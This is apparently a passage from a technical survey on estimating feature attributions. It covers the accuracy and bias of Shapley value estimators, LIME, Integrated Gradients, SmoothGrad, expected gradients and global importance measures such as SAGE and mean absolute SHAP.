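Another way to estimate Shapley values is to train a fast model h to predict v(S) from S, and then compute the exact Shapley values of h. Gradient-boosted trees are often used for h because TreeSHAP can explain them without sampling coalitions. The attributions are accurate if h is close to v, but otherwise they may contain *misspecification bias*, which remains even with unlimited evaluations of v.

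For example, a tree with only one split cannot represent the two-feature AND game. If it splits on feature 1, its best prediction is 0 when the feature is absent and ½ when it is present. This proxy's exact Shapley values are (½, 0), but the game's are (½, ½). Evaluating all four coalitions does not fix this error. KernelSHAP's additive function cannot represent AND either, but the weights μ and the fixed total ensure that its best fit still has the right Shapley values, which is not guaranteed for an arbitrary proxy.

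Witter, Liu and Musco (2025), in *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values*, correct the proxy by estimating what it missed. Shapley values are linear in the value function, so

$$\phi_i(v)=\phi_i(h)+\phi_i(v-h)$$

RegressionMSR computes the Shapley values of the proxy h exactly and estimates those of the residual v − h from sampled coalitions. In the AND example, the residual is −½ for {1}, 0 for {2} and ½ for {1, 2}. Its Shapley values are (0, ½), and adding them to the proxy's gives the correct (½, ½). If the proxy is close to v, the residuals are small, so the estimated correction has little variance.

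Using the same coalitions to fit the proxy h and to correct it makes the estimator biased, though still consistent. The proxy has already adapted to those coalitions, so its residuals are smaller there than elsewhere, and the correction is too small on average. *Cross-fitting* avoids this by using different coalitions for the two steps. For example, the algorithm can split the coalitions into ten parts, fit a proxy to nine of them and use the tenth for the correction, then repeat this for each part and average the results. Witter and colleagues prove that this makes the estimator unbiased.

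Whether cross-fitting is worth the extra work depends on the proxy. In 112 comparisons covering Shapley values and related attribution rules, it improved accuracy for tree proxies in 90 cases, and their error was typically 1.8 times as large without it. For linear proxies, it helped in only 53 cases, no better than chance. For Shapley values, the linear method without cross-fitting is identical to LeverageSHAP. Its mean relative squared error in the main experiment was 0.00046, similar to the 0.00054 with cross-fitting, so removing LeverageSHAP's bias did not improve accuracy.

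In that experiment, which used 40 evaluations per feature on eight data sets, the cross-fitted tree method had the lowest mean error, at 0.00014, compared with 0.00088 for KernelSHAP and 0.0015 for permutation sampling. On the data sets with 30 or more features, however, the model being explained was a random forest, which a tree proxy may fit unusually well. Tree proxies also did worse than KernelSHAP when there were very few evaluations.

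### OddSHAP and the 2026 benchmark

Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues combine a proxy, pairing and regression in OddSHAP. The method evaluates pairs of complementary coalitions and fits boosted trees to the results. It uses the trees only to select interactions that look important and have an odd number of features. Then it fits a new regression with the additive terms and the selected interactions, and computes the Shapley values of that fit. The regression weights prevent the trees' misspecification bias from carrying over to the result. If the selected interactions are poor, the estimate will be noisier, but it will still converge to the exact Shapley values as the sample approaches all 2^d coalitions.

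That protection requires a large enough budget. By default, if OddSHAP has fewer than ten evaluations per feature, it skips the regression and returns the Shapley values of the trees, which makes it an ordinary proxy method with no correction. With a large budget, the regression becomes slow, because its running time grows with the cube of the budget unless the user limits the number of interactions.

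The benchmark covers 30 predictions for each of eight value functions, and the table shows results for four of these functions at about 100 evaluations per feature. The entries are mean squared errors, in units of 0.00001 for all but the crime data. They depend on the scale of the model's output, so only comparisons within a column are meaningful. Average ranks cover all eight value functions, and a dash means the benchmark gives no result.

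| Estimator | Film-review text, 14 features | House prices, 15 features | Cancer, 30 features | Crime, 101 features (ordinary units) | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased KernelSHAP | 75 | 2,800 | 2,200 | 36 | 7.75 |
| Permutation sampling | 62 | 530 | 11 | 2.7 | 5.62 |
| LeverageSHAP | 7.7 | 34 | 3.2 | 0.75 | 3.25 |
| PolySHAP, up to groups of three | 8.0 | 0.032 | 4.0 | – | 3.25 |
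| Tree proxy without correction | 36 | 3.3 | 42 | 5.3 | 5.00 |
| RegressionMSR | 3.1 | 1.3 | 30 | 0.56 | 2.62 |
| Fractional factorial design | 160 | 0.18 | 0.064 | – | 5.75 |
| OddSHAP | 4.6 | 0.051 | 0.42 | 0.13 | 1.50 |

Unbiased KernelSHAP has nearly 700 times the error of LeverageSHAP on the cancer data and 48 times on the crime data. Permutation sampling is also unbiased but has much lower error on both datasets, so we can tell little about an estimator's accuracy at a given budget from its unbiasedness alone.

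Correcting the tree proxy reduces its error in every column, by a factor of about 12 for text but only 1.4 for cancer. LeverageSHAP has a lower error than either proxy method on the cancer data, although its additive function is much simpler. Adding groups of three reduces the error for house prices about a thousandfold compared with LeverageSHAP, but makes almost no difference for text.

The fractional factorial design evaluates a fixed set of coalitions and assumes that there are no interactions among five or more features. Of the methods in the table, it has the lowest error on the cancer data and the highest on the text data. Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues found that such interactions are largely negligible in the tree models they tested, but not in the neural networks. An estimator's accuracy on tree models is therefore weak evidence of its accuracy on neural networks, even though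 exact Shapley values are easiest to compute for trees.

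## What LIME and gradient methods estimate when they sample

The value function determines the Shapley values, so an estimator can draw coalitions in many ways and still estimate the same quantity. With LIME and several gradient methods, changing where the samples fall also changes the number the method converges to.

### How LIME turns samples into coefficients

Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, break the default version of LIME for tabular data into these steps:

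1. Divide each feature's range into p bins that hold equal shares of the training data (four by default).
2. Create n altered rows (5,000 by default). For each feature separately, pick a bin at random, then draw a value from a bell curve cut off at the edges of that bin.
3. Set zⱼ to 1 if feature j is in the same bin as in x, and to 0 otherwise. Give the row the weight π = exp(−k/(2ν²)), where k is the number of zeros and ν is the kernel width.
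4. Run f on the altered rows and fit a linear model of its output, with an intercept, by minimizing

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\pi_i\big(f(x_i)-\beta^\top z_i\big)^2+\lambda\|\beta\|^2$$

The coefficients β are the explanation, and the second term is a ridge penalty that pulls them towards zero. The penalty's default strength is λ = 1.

Garreau and von Luxburg prove that, without the penalty, the coefficients converge as n grows, and they derive the limit for any bounded model. Their formula simplifies to a difference between two averages:

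$$\beta_j=\mathbb{E}_\pi[f\mid z_j=1]-\mathbb{E}_\pi[f\mid z_j=0]$$

Here E_π is the average over altered rows, weighted by π. The coefficient compares the output when feature j stays in its bin with the output when it leaves.

This limit depends only on the bins that x falls in, not on its exact values. Two applicants whose features all fall in the same bins therefore get the same explanation, apart from sampling noise, even if the model scores them differently, so the coefficients cannot satisfy additivity in general. LIME also draws each feature separately, so the altered rows do not preserve correlations between features. The coefficient of a feature that the model never uses does have a limit of exactly zero.

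### What the bins change

Suppose a linear model contains the term x₁, the training values of x₁ are spread evenly from −10 to 10, and the row to explain has x₁ = 1. With four bins, the averages within the bins are −7.5, −2.5, 2.5 and 7.5. The row falls in the third bin, and the other three bins average −0.83, so LIME's coefficient is 2.5 + 0.83 = 3.33. A row with x₁ = 4.9 also gets 3.33, and one with x₁ = −1 gets −3.33. The marginal Shapley values for these rows are 1, 4.9 and −1.

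With five bins, x₁ = 1 falls in the middle bin. The values in that bin average 0, as do the values in the other four bins combined, so the coefficient is 0. It would still be 0 if the model multiplied x₁ by a thousand. Garreau and von Luxburg tried this on a linear model with ten features, and changing from four bins to five moved all ten coefficients close to zero. A user who reran the five-bin version would see the same near-zero coefficients every time and might conclude that the features did not matter.

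The kernel width affects the limit for nonlinear models but not for linear ones. The default kernel is so wide that the explanation is hardly local. Garreau and von Luxburg give the default as ν = √(0.75d), so a row in the same bins as x has a weight of 1, and a row with every feature in a different bin still has a weight of exp(−2/3) ≈ 0.51. *Green LIME* (Stadler, Müller and Harman, 2025) gives the default as ¾√d, which would lower the minimum weight to 0.41.

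### Kernel width: from leave-one-out to Banzhaf

For images and text, LIME can switch patches or words on and off, so it needs no bins. Each sample is then a coalition, written as a mask of ones and zeros. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (Lin, Covert and Lee, 2023) derives what LIME's regression computes at the two extremes of kernel width, assuming every mask is equally likely and there is no regularization penalty.

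With a very wide kernel, all masks have the same weight and the coefficients are *Banzhaf values*. A feature's Banzhaf value is its marginal contribution averaged equally over all coalitions of the other features. With a very narrow kernel, only the full mask and the masks with one feature missing matter, and the coefficients are *leave-one-out* values. A feature's leave-one-out value is the drop in output when that feature is removed from the full input. The wide-kernel result follows from earlier work in game theory. Lin and colleagues support the narrow-kernel result with an argument and numerical calculations, but they don't prove it.

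In the special case where each absent feature multiplies a mask's weight by the same number q, as in the tabular version, the weighted masks behave like masks in which each feature is independently present with probability r = 1/(1 + q). For an AND of three features, the average output is r² when feature 1 is present, since the other two must also be present, and 0 when it is absent. Feature 1's coefficient is the difference, r², which is 1/4 for a very wide kernel (q = 1) and approaches 1 as the kernel narrows.

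| Method | Share of each feature | Sum of the shares |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out (LIME with a very narrow kernel) | 1 | 3 |
| Shapley value | 1/3 | 1 |
| Banzhaf value (LIME with a very wide kernel) | 1/4 | 3/4 |

All three are exact, but only the Shapley values add up to the output. An intermediate kernel would give 1/3 here, but it would give 0.58 for an AND of two features, where the Shapley value is 1/2. KernelSHAP avoids this problem by using different weights and fixing the total.

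The kernel width can reverse the sign of a coefficient. Suppose feature 1 raises the output by 1 when feature 2 is absent and lowers it by 0.5 when feature 2 is present. The wide kernel averages the two cases and gives 0.25, while the narrow kernel gives −0.5. Such reversals also happen with trained models. Garreau and von Luxburg found one in a model of wine quality. In *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, Mardaoui and Garreau (2021) found that the word "came" in a review had a negative coefficient at a kernel width of about 0.1 and a positive one above 0.2, a range that includes the default of 0.25. Taking more samples would make each sign more certain but would not remove the disagreement between widths.

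Lin and colleagues calculated that, at LIME's default widths, the regression is nearly identical to the Banzhaf value for inputs with 10 to 25 features. For text, this holds only approximately in practice, because the software does not draw all masks with equal probability. According to Mardaoui and Garreau, the text version first picks how many distinct words to delete, from one to all of them, and then which ones. Every sample therefore lacks at least one word, so if a three-word text scores 1 only when all three words are present, every sample scores 0. LIME's estimate for each word then converges to zero, which matches none of the values in the table.

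### When the ridge penalty takes over

The penalty biases the coefficients towards zero, and the size of the bias depends on the total weight of the samples. In a regression with one on/off feature and no intercept, the penalized coefficient is the unpenalized one multiplied by

$$\frac{A}{A+\lambda},\qquad A=\sum_i\pi_i z_i^2$$

With 5,000 samples, half of them with the feature present, and weights near 1, A is about 2,500 and the factor is 0.9996. If the weights are around 0.0001, A is 0.25 and the factor is 0.2, so the coefficient shrinks by four-fifths. The bias disappears as n grows, because A grows with n and λ stays at 1. The estimator is consistent, but it may need a very large n to get close to the unbiased value.

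The penalty is harmless at the default settings for tables and text. Garreau and von Luxburg saw no visible effect at λ = 1 with 5,000 samples, though λ = 1,000 clearly shrank the coefficients. Their statement that all coefficients tend to zero as the kernel narrows is true of the penalized software at a fixed sample size. Without a penalty, the large-sample limit tends instead to a leave-one-out comparison between bins.

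*GLIME* (Tan, Tian and Li, 2023) reports the most serious problems in image explanations. It writes the weight of a mask with k absent patches as exp(−k/σ²), with σ = 0.25 by default. With 20 patches, a mask with one patch missing has a weight of about 10⁻⁷, and a mask with half missing about 10⁻⁷⁰. Random masks nearly always have about half their patches missing. It would take nearly 500 billion random samples for the masks with one patch missing to reach a combined weight of 1, the strength of the penalty.

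Lin and colleagues use a different formula for the same software. Their weight depends on the cosine distance between the mask and the full mask, 1 − √(|S|/d). With their default for images, a half-full mask has a weight of 0.71. If a report gives a kernel width of 0.25 without the distance formula, readers can't identify the target or tell whether the penalty matters.

Tan and colleagues found that when the weights are tiny, switching off the penalty made LIME only slightly more stable, because a regression with almost no effective data has no well-determined solution. Setting all weights to 1 helped more, but LIME then estimates the Banzhaf value instead.

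GLIME instead builds the weights into the sampling distribution. In GLIME-Binomial, each patch is present with probability 1/(1 + e^(−1/σ²)), and every sample counts equally. As the number of samples grows, it converges to the same limit as LIME when the penalty is negligible. Tan and colleagues tested the methods on 100 ImageNet photographs, comparing the top 20 patches from runs with different random seeds. With more than 2,000 samples at σ = 0.25, two LIME lists shared only about 40% of the patches that appeared in either. GLIME's lists were stable after 200 to 400 samples.

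Part of that stability may be uninformative. Taken at face value, the formula removes a given patch about once in nine million draws at σ = 0.25. Two thousand samples of an image with 20 patches would then almost certainly all be the unaltered image, and runs with no altered images can agree without providing any information about the patches. The case for GLIME is stronger at larger σ, where it still needed fewer samples than LIME. Tan and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the number of samples each method needs. The bound for LIME is exponentially larger, but it does not establish how many samples LIME actually needs.

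### LIME without bins

Some versions of LIME skip the bins and fit the linear model to the feature values themselves. Wang, Ragodos and colleagues (2024), in *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, prove that this version recovers a linear model f(x) = βᵀx exactly in the large-sample limit, if it draws its samples from a standard normal distribution centred on x. Let X be the matrix of samples and W the diagonal matrix of their weights. Because the outputs are exactly Xβ, the ridge solution is

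$$\hat u=(X^\top WX+I)^{-1}X^\top WX\,\beta$$

The entries of XᵀWX grow in proportion to the number of samples, while the identity matrix I from the penalty stays the same. The two large matrices therefore cancel in the limit and leave β. The weights do not affect this limit because a linear model fits every sample perfectly, near or far.

The recovered β is a slope, not a contribution. Stadler and colleagues multiply each coefficient by the feature's standardized value. For a linear model, this gives βⱼ times the difference between xⱼ and its mean, which is the marginal Shapley value.

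For a curved model, the limit again depends on the kernel width. Visani, Bagli and Chesani (2020) show the trade-off in *OptiLIME* on a model with one feature. A narrow kernel gives a line that fits the model well near x but changes from run to run, while a wide kernel gives a stable line that fits poorly. They also argue that LIME doesn't need a ridge penalty, which statisticians use to control noise, because the model's outputs contain no noise.

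The method searches for the widest kernel that still reaches a chosen quality of fit. In a model of mortality risk, it found that an extra year of age raised the risk score by 3.56 for a 65-year-old and by 0.79 for a 49-year-old. The kernel was somewhat wider for the older person, so the two estimates cover neighbourhoods of different sizes, which could explain part of the gap.

Stadler and colleagues warn that two runs can even give opposite answers about whether a feature raises or lowers the prediction. They choose the sample points by optimal experimental design, a branch of statistics for choosing the most informative measurements, which lets them use far fewer model calls. Careful placement can remove most of the variation between runs, but the answer still depends partly on where the points are. For example, a line fitted to f(x) = x³ at the points −a and a has a slope of a², which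 is 1 for a = 1 and 0.25 for a = 0.5.

### Integrated Gradients and its step size

Integrated Gradients replaces on/off masks with a gradual change from a baseline x′ to the input x. The attribution to feature i is

$$\mathrm{IG}_i=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)\,d\alpha$$

The product x₁x₂x₃ extends the three-feature AND to fractional inputs, and its derivative with respect to each feature at (α, α, α) is α². LIME's coefficient r² is this derivative at α = r. Integrated Gradients averages the derivative along the line from α = 0 to α = 1, which gives 1/3, the Shapley value.

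The baseline and the path define the target. The points where a program evaluates the gradient affect only the numerical error, as long as it weights them correctly. For f(x) = x² with a baseline of 0 and x = 1, the gradient at a point α on the path is 2α, and the exact attribution is 1. A left Riemann sum with ten steps evaluates the gradient at 0, 0.1, …, 0.9 and gives 0.9 on every run. The table compares this sum with other rules that use ten gradients, and adds f(x) = x³, where the exact attribution is also 1.

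| Rule | Result for x² | Result for x³ |
|---|---|---|
| Left end of each step | 0.9 | 0.855 |
| Right end of each step | 1.1 | 1.155 |
| Midpoint of each step | 1 | 0.9975 |
| Ten random points on the path | 1 on average, typical error 0.18 | 1 on average, typical error 0.28 |
| One random point in each step | 1 on average, typical error 0.02 | 1 on average, typical error 0.03 |

The midpoint rule is exact for x² because the gradient is a straight line. The random rules are unbiased for any model with an integrable gradient, but ten fully random points usually give a larger error here than the biased left sum. Placing one random point in each step keeps the estimate unbiased and removes most of the noise.

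The error of a left or right sum typically falls as 1/m, where m is the number of steps. For a right sum, *Explainability of genotype embedding models through observed cohort paths* (2026) bounds the error in the total by L‖x − x′‖²/(2m), where L limits how fast the gradient can change. For x², L is 2 and the bound with ten steps is 0.1, exactly the error in the table. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026), which proposes a variant of the method that follows causal paths, found that doubling the steps roughly halved the error in the total on synthetic data with 100 features.

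The midpoint rule's error can fall as 1/m² for smooth models. *From Baselines to Transport Geodesics* (2026) notes that the midpoint rule needs no more gradient evaluations than the left sum, but uses the left sum because it is simpler. The midpoint rule seems the better default for most applications of Integrated Gradients, though it can still fail if the model changes abruptly. Suppose the output stays at 0 until x = 0.96 and then rises linearly to 1. The last of ten midpoints is 0.95, so every sampled gradient is zero and the attribution is 0 instead of 1.

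One gradient evaluation is rarely enough. The popular shortcut *gradient × input* multiplies the gradient at x by x, which is a right sum with one step and a baseline of zero. For x² at x = 1 it gives 2, twice the correct attribution. Sarpong and Commey put the usual number of steps between 20 and 300, but some inputs need more. *XU-RS* (2026), which explains a language model's uncertainty about its answers, used 512 points for 123 of its 128 baselines and 2,048 for the other five. This took 73,216 gradient evaluations, compared with 262,144 if every baseline had used 2,048 points. *XU-RS* did not run the larger calculation, so the accuracy lost, if any, is unknown.

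### What the additivity gap misses

With exact integrals, the attributions sum to f(x) − f(x′), because by the chain rule the sum of the integrals equals the total change in f along the path. The difference between the computed sum and this total, called the *additivity gap*, is therefore a quick check on the step size. The gap would reveal the failure in the example with the abrupt climb, where the attributions sum to 0 but the output rises by 1.

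*A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) proves that the gap equals the numerical error of the summed integral. Errors in individual features can cancel in that sum. Take the model

$$f(x_1,x_2)=x_1^2+2x_2-x_2^2$$

with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1). The exact attributions are 1 and 1. The ten-step left sum gives 0.9 and 1.1, which add up to the correct total of 2, so the gap is zero. With a single step, the attributions are 0 and 2 and the gap is still zero. A large gap proves that something is wrong, but a small one can't guarantee the individual attributions.

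A better check compares the attributions themselves at different step counts. *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (2026) divides a prediction among 16,384 paths through an image classifier and uses 512 steps as its reference. On 1,012 images of the digit 3, the gap was below 1% of the change in output even at the smallest step counts tested. The lists of top-ranked paths took more steps to settle. At 64 steps, they overlapped with the reference lists by more than 0.9 for the vast majority of images. A user who stopped adding steps once the gap fell below 1% could have ended up with a ranking that had not yet settled.

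*GNN-VIEW* (2026), a tool for explaining weather and climate models, reports both the gap and the correlation between attributions from m and 2m steps. The correlation can reveal errors that cancel in the total, but not an error that scales every attribution by the same factor, which the gap would reveal. Neither check shows whether the baseline suits the question.

### SmoothGrad explains a smoothed model

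SmoothGrad averages the gradients at many copies of the input, each with random noise ε added. For f(x) = x³ at x = 0, the gradient is 0. With normally distributed noise of standard deviation σ = 0.5, each noisy copy has a gradient of 3ε², and the average is 3 × 0.25 = 0.75. An estimate from fifty samples has a typical error of 0.15 around that value, and with more samples the estimate converges to 0.75 rather than 0.

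The reason is that the average gradient belongs to another model, whose output at x is the average of f over the noise:

$$\tilde f(x)=\mathbb{E}\big[(x+\varepsilon)^3\big]=x^3+3\sigma^2x$$

This smoothed model has a slope of 3σ² = 0.75 at zero. Sarpong and Commey state the general result that, under mild conditions, the signed SmoothGrad average is exactly the gradient of the smoothed model. It is an unbiased estimate of that gradient and, in most cases, a biased estimate of the gradient of f. The result doesn't cover the common variant that takes absolute values before averaging.

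The smoothed gradient may be what the user wants. The function x + 0.01 sin(1000x) is almost a straight line, but its gradient is 11 at x = 0 and −9 at x = 0.00314. SmoothGrad with σ = 0.5 gives 1, the slope visible on a graph. An explanation should report the noise level because it determines which variations in the function are averaged out.

LIME without bins estimates the same quantity. Tan and colleagues show that SmoothGrad is equivalent to fitting an unweighted, unpenalized linear model to the outputs for inputs with normal noise. In the example, a line fitted to the pairs (ε, ε³) has an expected slope of E[ε⁴]/E[ε²] = 3σ², again 0.75. One variant of GLIME uses this kind of noise for images instead of switching patches on and off, so it needs no reference colour to fill in absent patches. However, its explanation describes the effect of small changes to the pixels, whereas LIME's describes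 the effect of removing whole patches.

### Expected gradients

*Expected gradients* averages Integrated Gradients over many baselines from a background distribution. A direct calculation would compute a full integral for every baseline. The usual estimator draws a baseline X′ and a path point α together and needs only one gradient per draw:

$$\mathrm{EG}_i=\mathbb{E}_{X',\,\alpha}\Big[(x_i-X'_i)\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(X'+\alpha(x-X')\big)\Big]$$

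This is unbiased for the same reason that Štrumbelj and Kononenko can use one comparison row per feature order.

Joint sampling also tends to use a fixed budget well. Suppose f(x) = x² and x = 3. In a large background, half the rows have the value 0 and half have the value 2. These baselines give attributions of 9 and 5, so the target is 7. With a budget of 100 gradients, using ten random baselines with ten random path points each gives a typical error of 0.73, while using 100 random baselines with one random path point each gives 0.42. The first error is larger because extra points on the same path cannot reduce the error from using only ten baselines.

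The attributions should sum to f(x) minus the average output over the background. In any finite sample, their sum will differ from this value by a random error that shrinks as the number of draws grows.

The shap package offers this kind of estimator for neural networks under the name GradientSHAP, and Sarpong and Commey list it among the methods for approximating Shapley values. Even with a single baseline, its limit can differ from the marginal Shapley values. For f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂², with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1), the coalition values are those of a two-feature AND, so both Shapley values are 1/2. Along the straight path, the gradients are α² and 2α², so Integrated Gradients gives 1/3 and 2/3. Both pairs sum to 1, so the additivity gap is zero for each. The results differ because the Shapley calculation uses only the four corners of the square between baseline and input, while Integrated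 Gradients uses the model's gradients along the diagonal.

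## Bias from log-odds, losses, absolute values and rankings

Many of the estimators described so far are averages, and averaging unbiased terms gives an unbiased result. That guarantee ends when someone applies a nonlinear function to the average, for example by converting a probability to log-odds, computing a loss, dropping minus signs or sorting the features. Suppose ā is the average of K independent draws with mean a and standard deviation s, and g is a smooth function. For large K,

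$$\mathbb{E}[g(\bar a)]-g(a)\approx\frac{g''(a)\,s^2}{2K}$$

This difference is the *plug-in bias*. It is positive where g curves upwards, negative where g curves downwards, and zero if g is a straight line. Averaging many values of g(ā) does not remove it. *On Nesting Monte Carlo Estimators* (2017) proves this with the squared difference between a quantity and a noisy estimate of it. The correct answer is zero, but every noisy estimate gives a positive number, so the average stays above zero however many estimates are used.

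### Log-odds

People often explain a classifier's log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), instead of its probability p. Suppose that for some coalition half the background rows give a prediction of 0.5 and half give 0.99. The average prediction is 0.745, which has log-odds of 1.07. An estimate from a single random row is either 0 or 4.60, so single-row estimates average 2.30. More rows bring the average estimate closer to 1.07:

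| Background rows per estimate | Average estimated log-odds | Bias |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.30 | 1.23 |
| 2 | 1.68 | 0.61 |
| 10 | 1.12 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 1.08 | 0.004 |

The bias carries over to the attributions. For a one-feature model whose output for x is 0.99, the correct attribution is 4.595 − 1.072 = 3.523, but single-row estimates average 2.298. Štrumbelj and Kononenko's shortcut of using one comparison row per order therefore converges to the wrong number when there is a log-odds step.

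The figure of 2.30 is correct for one of two possible targets. One value function takes the log-odds of the average prediction, which is 1.07 here. The other takes the average of the log-odds, which is exactly 2.30, and a single row estimates it without bias. Explaining a boosted-tree classifier on its raw log-odds scale uses the second. The gap of 1.23 is a target mismatch, so an explanation in log-odds should state which average it uses.

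When the target is the log-odds of the average, a simple correction removes most of the plug-in bias. Since the bias is roughly proportional to 1/K, an estimate from half the rows has about twice the bias. Doubling the full estimate and subtracting the average of the two half-sample estimates therefore cancels the leading term of the bias. In the example, estimates average 1.0943 with 20 rows and 1.1221 with 10. The corrected average is 2 × 1.0943 − 1.1221 = 1.0665, against a target of 1.0721, so the bias falls from 0.022 to −0.006. *When (not) to trust Monte Carlo approximations for hierarchical Bayesian inference* (2025) derives a different correction for another nonlinear function. Its simulations also show a small negative bias after correction, which falls as 1/K².

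*Efficient Debiased Evidence Estimation by Multilevel Monte Carlo Sampling* (2020) shows that, without a correction, if the bias falls as 1/K, reducing the error tenfold takes a hundred times as many outer samples and ten times as many inner ones. The total work grows a thousandfold, compared with a hundredfold for ordinary sampling. *On importance sampling and independent Metropolis-Hastings with an unbounded weight function* (2024) notes that an unbiased inner estimate restores the ordinary rate.

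### Losses: SAGE and Shapley effects

Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, proposed SAGE, which measures how much each feature contributes to a model's accuracy over a whole data set. Its value function is the reduction in expected loss compared with predicting the average output for everyone:

$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f_\varnothing,Y)\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f_S(X_S),Y)\big]$$

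Here ℓ is a loss such as squared error, Y is the true outcome, and f_S is the model's average output when the features outside S are absent. The SAGE values are the Shapley values of this v.

A program has to estimate f_S from K draws of the absent features before it can compute the loss. With squared loss, the noise in that estimate adds to the expected loss:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat f_S-y)^2\big]=(f_S-y)^2+\frac{\tau_S^2}{K}$$

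where τ_S² is the variance of the output as the absent features vary. The extra loss is zero when all the features are present and usually largest for small coalitions, which leave more features free to vary. Small coalitions therefore look worse than they are, and adding features seems to help more than it does.

Suppose Y = X₁ + X₂, where the two features are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, and the model predicts Y perfectly. The data also contain an independent third feature, which the model ignores. The exact SAGE values are 1, 1 and 0. The table shows the average estimates for two ways of handling the empty coalition.

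| Calculation | Features 1 and 2, each | Unused feature | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| K draws for every coalition | 1 + 1/K | 0 | 2 + 2/K |
| K draws, but an exact average for the empty coalition | 1 + 1/(3K) | −2/(3K) | 2 |

The middle row doubles the importance of both useful features at K = 1 and adds 1% at K = 100. The last row matches Covert and colleagues' published algorithm, which computes the empty coalition's prediction from the whole data set. The total is then correct, but the extra loss lowers the score of whichever feature comes first in each order. The unused feature therefore gets a negative score, as if it made the model worse: −0.067 at K = 10 and −0.0013 at K = 512. Covert and colleagues used 512 background rows for three of their data sets and 128 for images of digits, so the bias in their results was probably small.

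Their confidence intervals would not show this bias. Their convergence proof assumes that both the number of inner draws, K, and the number of outer samples go to infinity, but the intervals and the stopping rule depend only on the scatter between outer samples. If K stays at 10, the interval narrows around the biased value and the program reports convergence. Covert and Lee later adapted unbiased KernelSHAP to SAGE, but their proof that it stays unbiased assumes the inner average is exact.

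For squared loss, subtracting s²/K from each squared error removes the bias exactly, where s² is the sample variance of the K outputs, computed with K − 1 in the denominator. Multiplying the errors of two independent estimates of f_S, instead of squaring one error, works too. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, also rises on average when the predicted probability is noisy, but no such subtraction removes its bias completely. More inner draws or the half-sample correction can reduce it.

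Researchers in sensitivity analysis encountered the same problem with *Shapley effects*, which divide the variance of a model's output among its inputs. Covert and colleagues show that these are SAGE values under squared loss with the model's output in place of Y. The usual value function is Var(E[f(X) | X_S]), the variance of the average output given the features in S. For feature 1 in the example, it equals 1. Averaging three draws for each value of X₁ and then taking the variance of those averages gives 1.33 in expectation, because noise in the averages adds to their variance.

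*Shapley effect estimation in reliability-oriented sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs* (2022) describes a way to avoid the bias by changing the value function. The new value of a set S is the average variance that remains when the features *outside* S are fixed, which equals the total variance minus the usual value of the complement of S. A feature's contribution in any order therefore equals its contribution in the reverse order under the usual value function, so the Shapley values are the same. Because the new value is an average of variances, sample variances estimate it without bias. *Variance reduction for estimation of Shapley effects* (2018) uses this estimator with only three inner draws. *A simple algorithm for global sensitivity analysis with Shapley effects* (2020) gives another unbiased estimator, based on random orders of the inputs.

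### Mean absolute and mean squared SHAP

SAGE needs the true outcomes. A more common measure of global importance averages the absolute SHAP values, or less often their squares, over many rows. This prevents positive and negative attributions from cancelling, but it also prevents positive and negative sampling errors from cancelling.

Suppose a feature's true attribution is 0 for every row, and each estimate has a normally distributed error with standard deviation σ. The average absolute estimate is σ√(2/π), or about 0.8σ. Explaining more rows brings the average closer to 0.8σ rather than to 0. With σ = 0.05, the feature gets an importance of about 0.04 and ranks above a feature with a constant attribution of 0.03 and little error. Permutation sampling avoids this for a feature that never changes v, but KernelSHAP may not.

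For squares, the bias is σ² whatever the true attribution, because the average of φ̂² is φ² + σ². Two independent runs remove it. If φ̂_A and φ̂_B are unbiased estimates from separate samples, the average of their product is

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat\phi_A\hat\phi_B]=\mathbb{E}[\hat\phi_A]\,\mathbb{E}[\hat\phi_B]=\phi^2$$

*Unbiased least squares regression via averaged stochastic gradient descent* (2024) uses such a product to estimate the squared bias of a regression method. The same product would also remove the apparent bias in Covert and Lee's plot of their provably unbiased estimator.

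Nothing comparable exists for absolute values. The expected value of any function of normally distributed estimates changes smoothly with φ, but |φ| has a corner at zero, so no such function can average |φ| for every φ. Two runs can still help bracket |φ|, because multiplying one run's estimate by the sign of the other's gives a result that is too low on average, except when φ is zero, where the average is correct.

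| True attribution | Average absolute estimate | Average of one run's estimate times the other run's sign |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80σ | 0 |
| σ | 1.17σ | 0.68σ |
| 2σ | 2.02σ | 1.91σ |
| 3σ | 3.00σ | 2.99σ |

The bias therefore matters mainly for weak features. A chart of the top few features may be accurate while the lower half of the list is mostly noise, which is a problem for anyone using the chart to decide which features to drop.

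### Importance in the true regression function

An analyst with a fitted model can evaluate it on any row, so once the background is fixed, sampling is the only source of error in the attributions. A researcher who wants to know which patient characteristics matter for a disease needs to explain μ₀(x) = E[Y | X = x], the true average outcome for people with features x, which nobody can evaluate directly.

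Importance scores for a fitted model approximate those for the true function μ₀ only as well as the model approximates μ₀. *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) states that, under squared loss, conditional SAGE values converge to the importance defined by μ₀ if the model converges to μ₀. *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations* (2026) splits the error of an estimated SAGE value into a sampling part, which falls as 1/√n, and a part due to the model's excess risk (how much worse it predicts than the best possible model). The sampling part is often smaller.

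Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)*, construct confidence intervals for the mean absolute and mean squared SHAP values of μ₀. They use the marginal value function. Writing φ(X) for one feature's true SHAP value at a random row X, their target is

$$\theta_p=\mathbb{E}\,|\phi(X)|^p$$

with p = 1 for mean absolute SHAP and p = 2 for mean squared SHAP.

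The obvious estimate learns a SHAP curve φ̂ from data and averages its pth power. For p = 2, if the learned curve is off by e, then

$$\hat\phi^2=\phi^2+2\phi e+e^2$$

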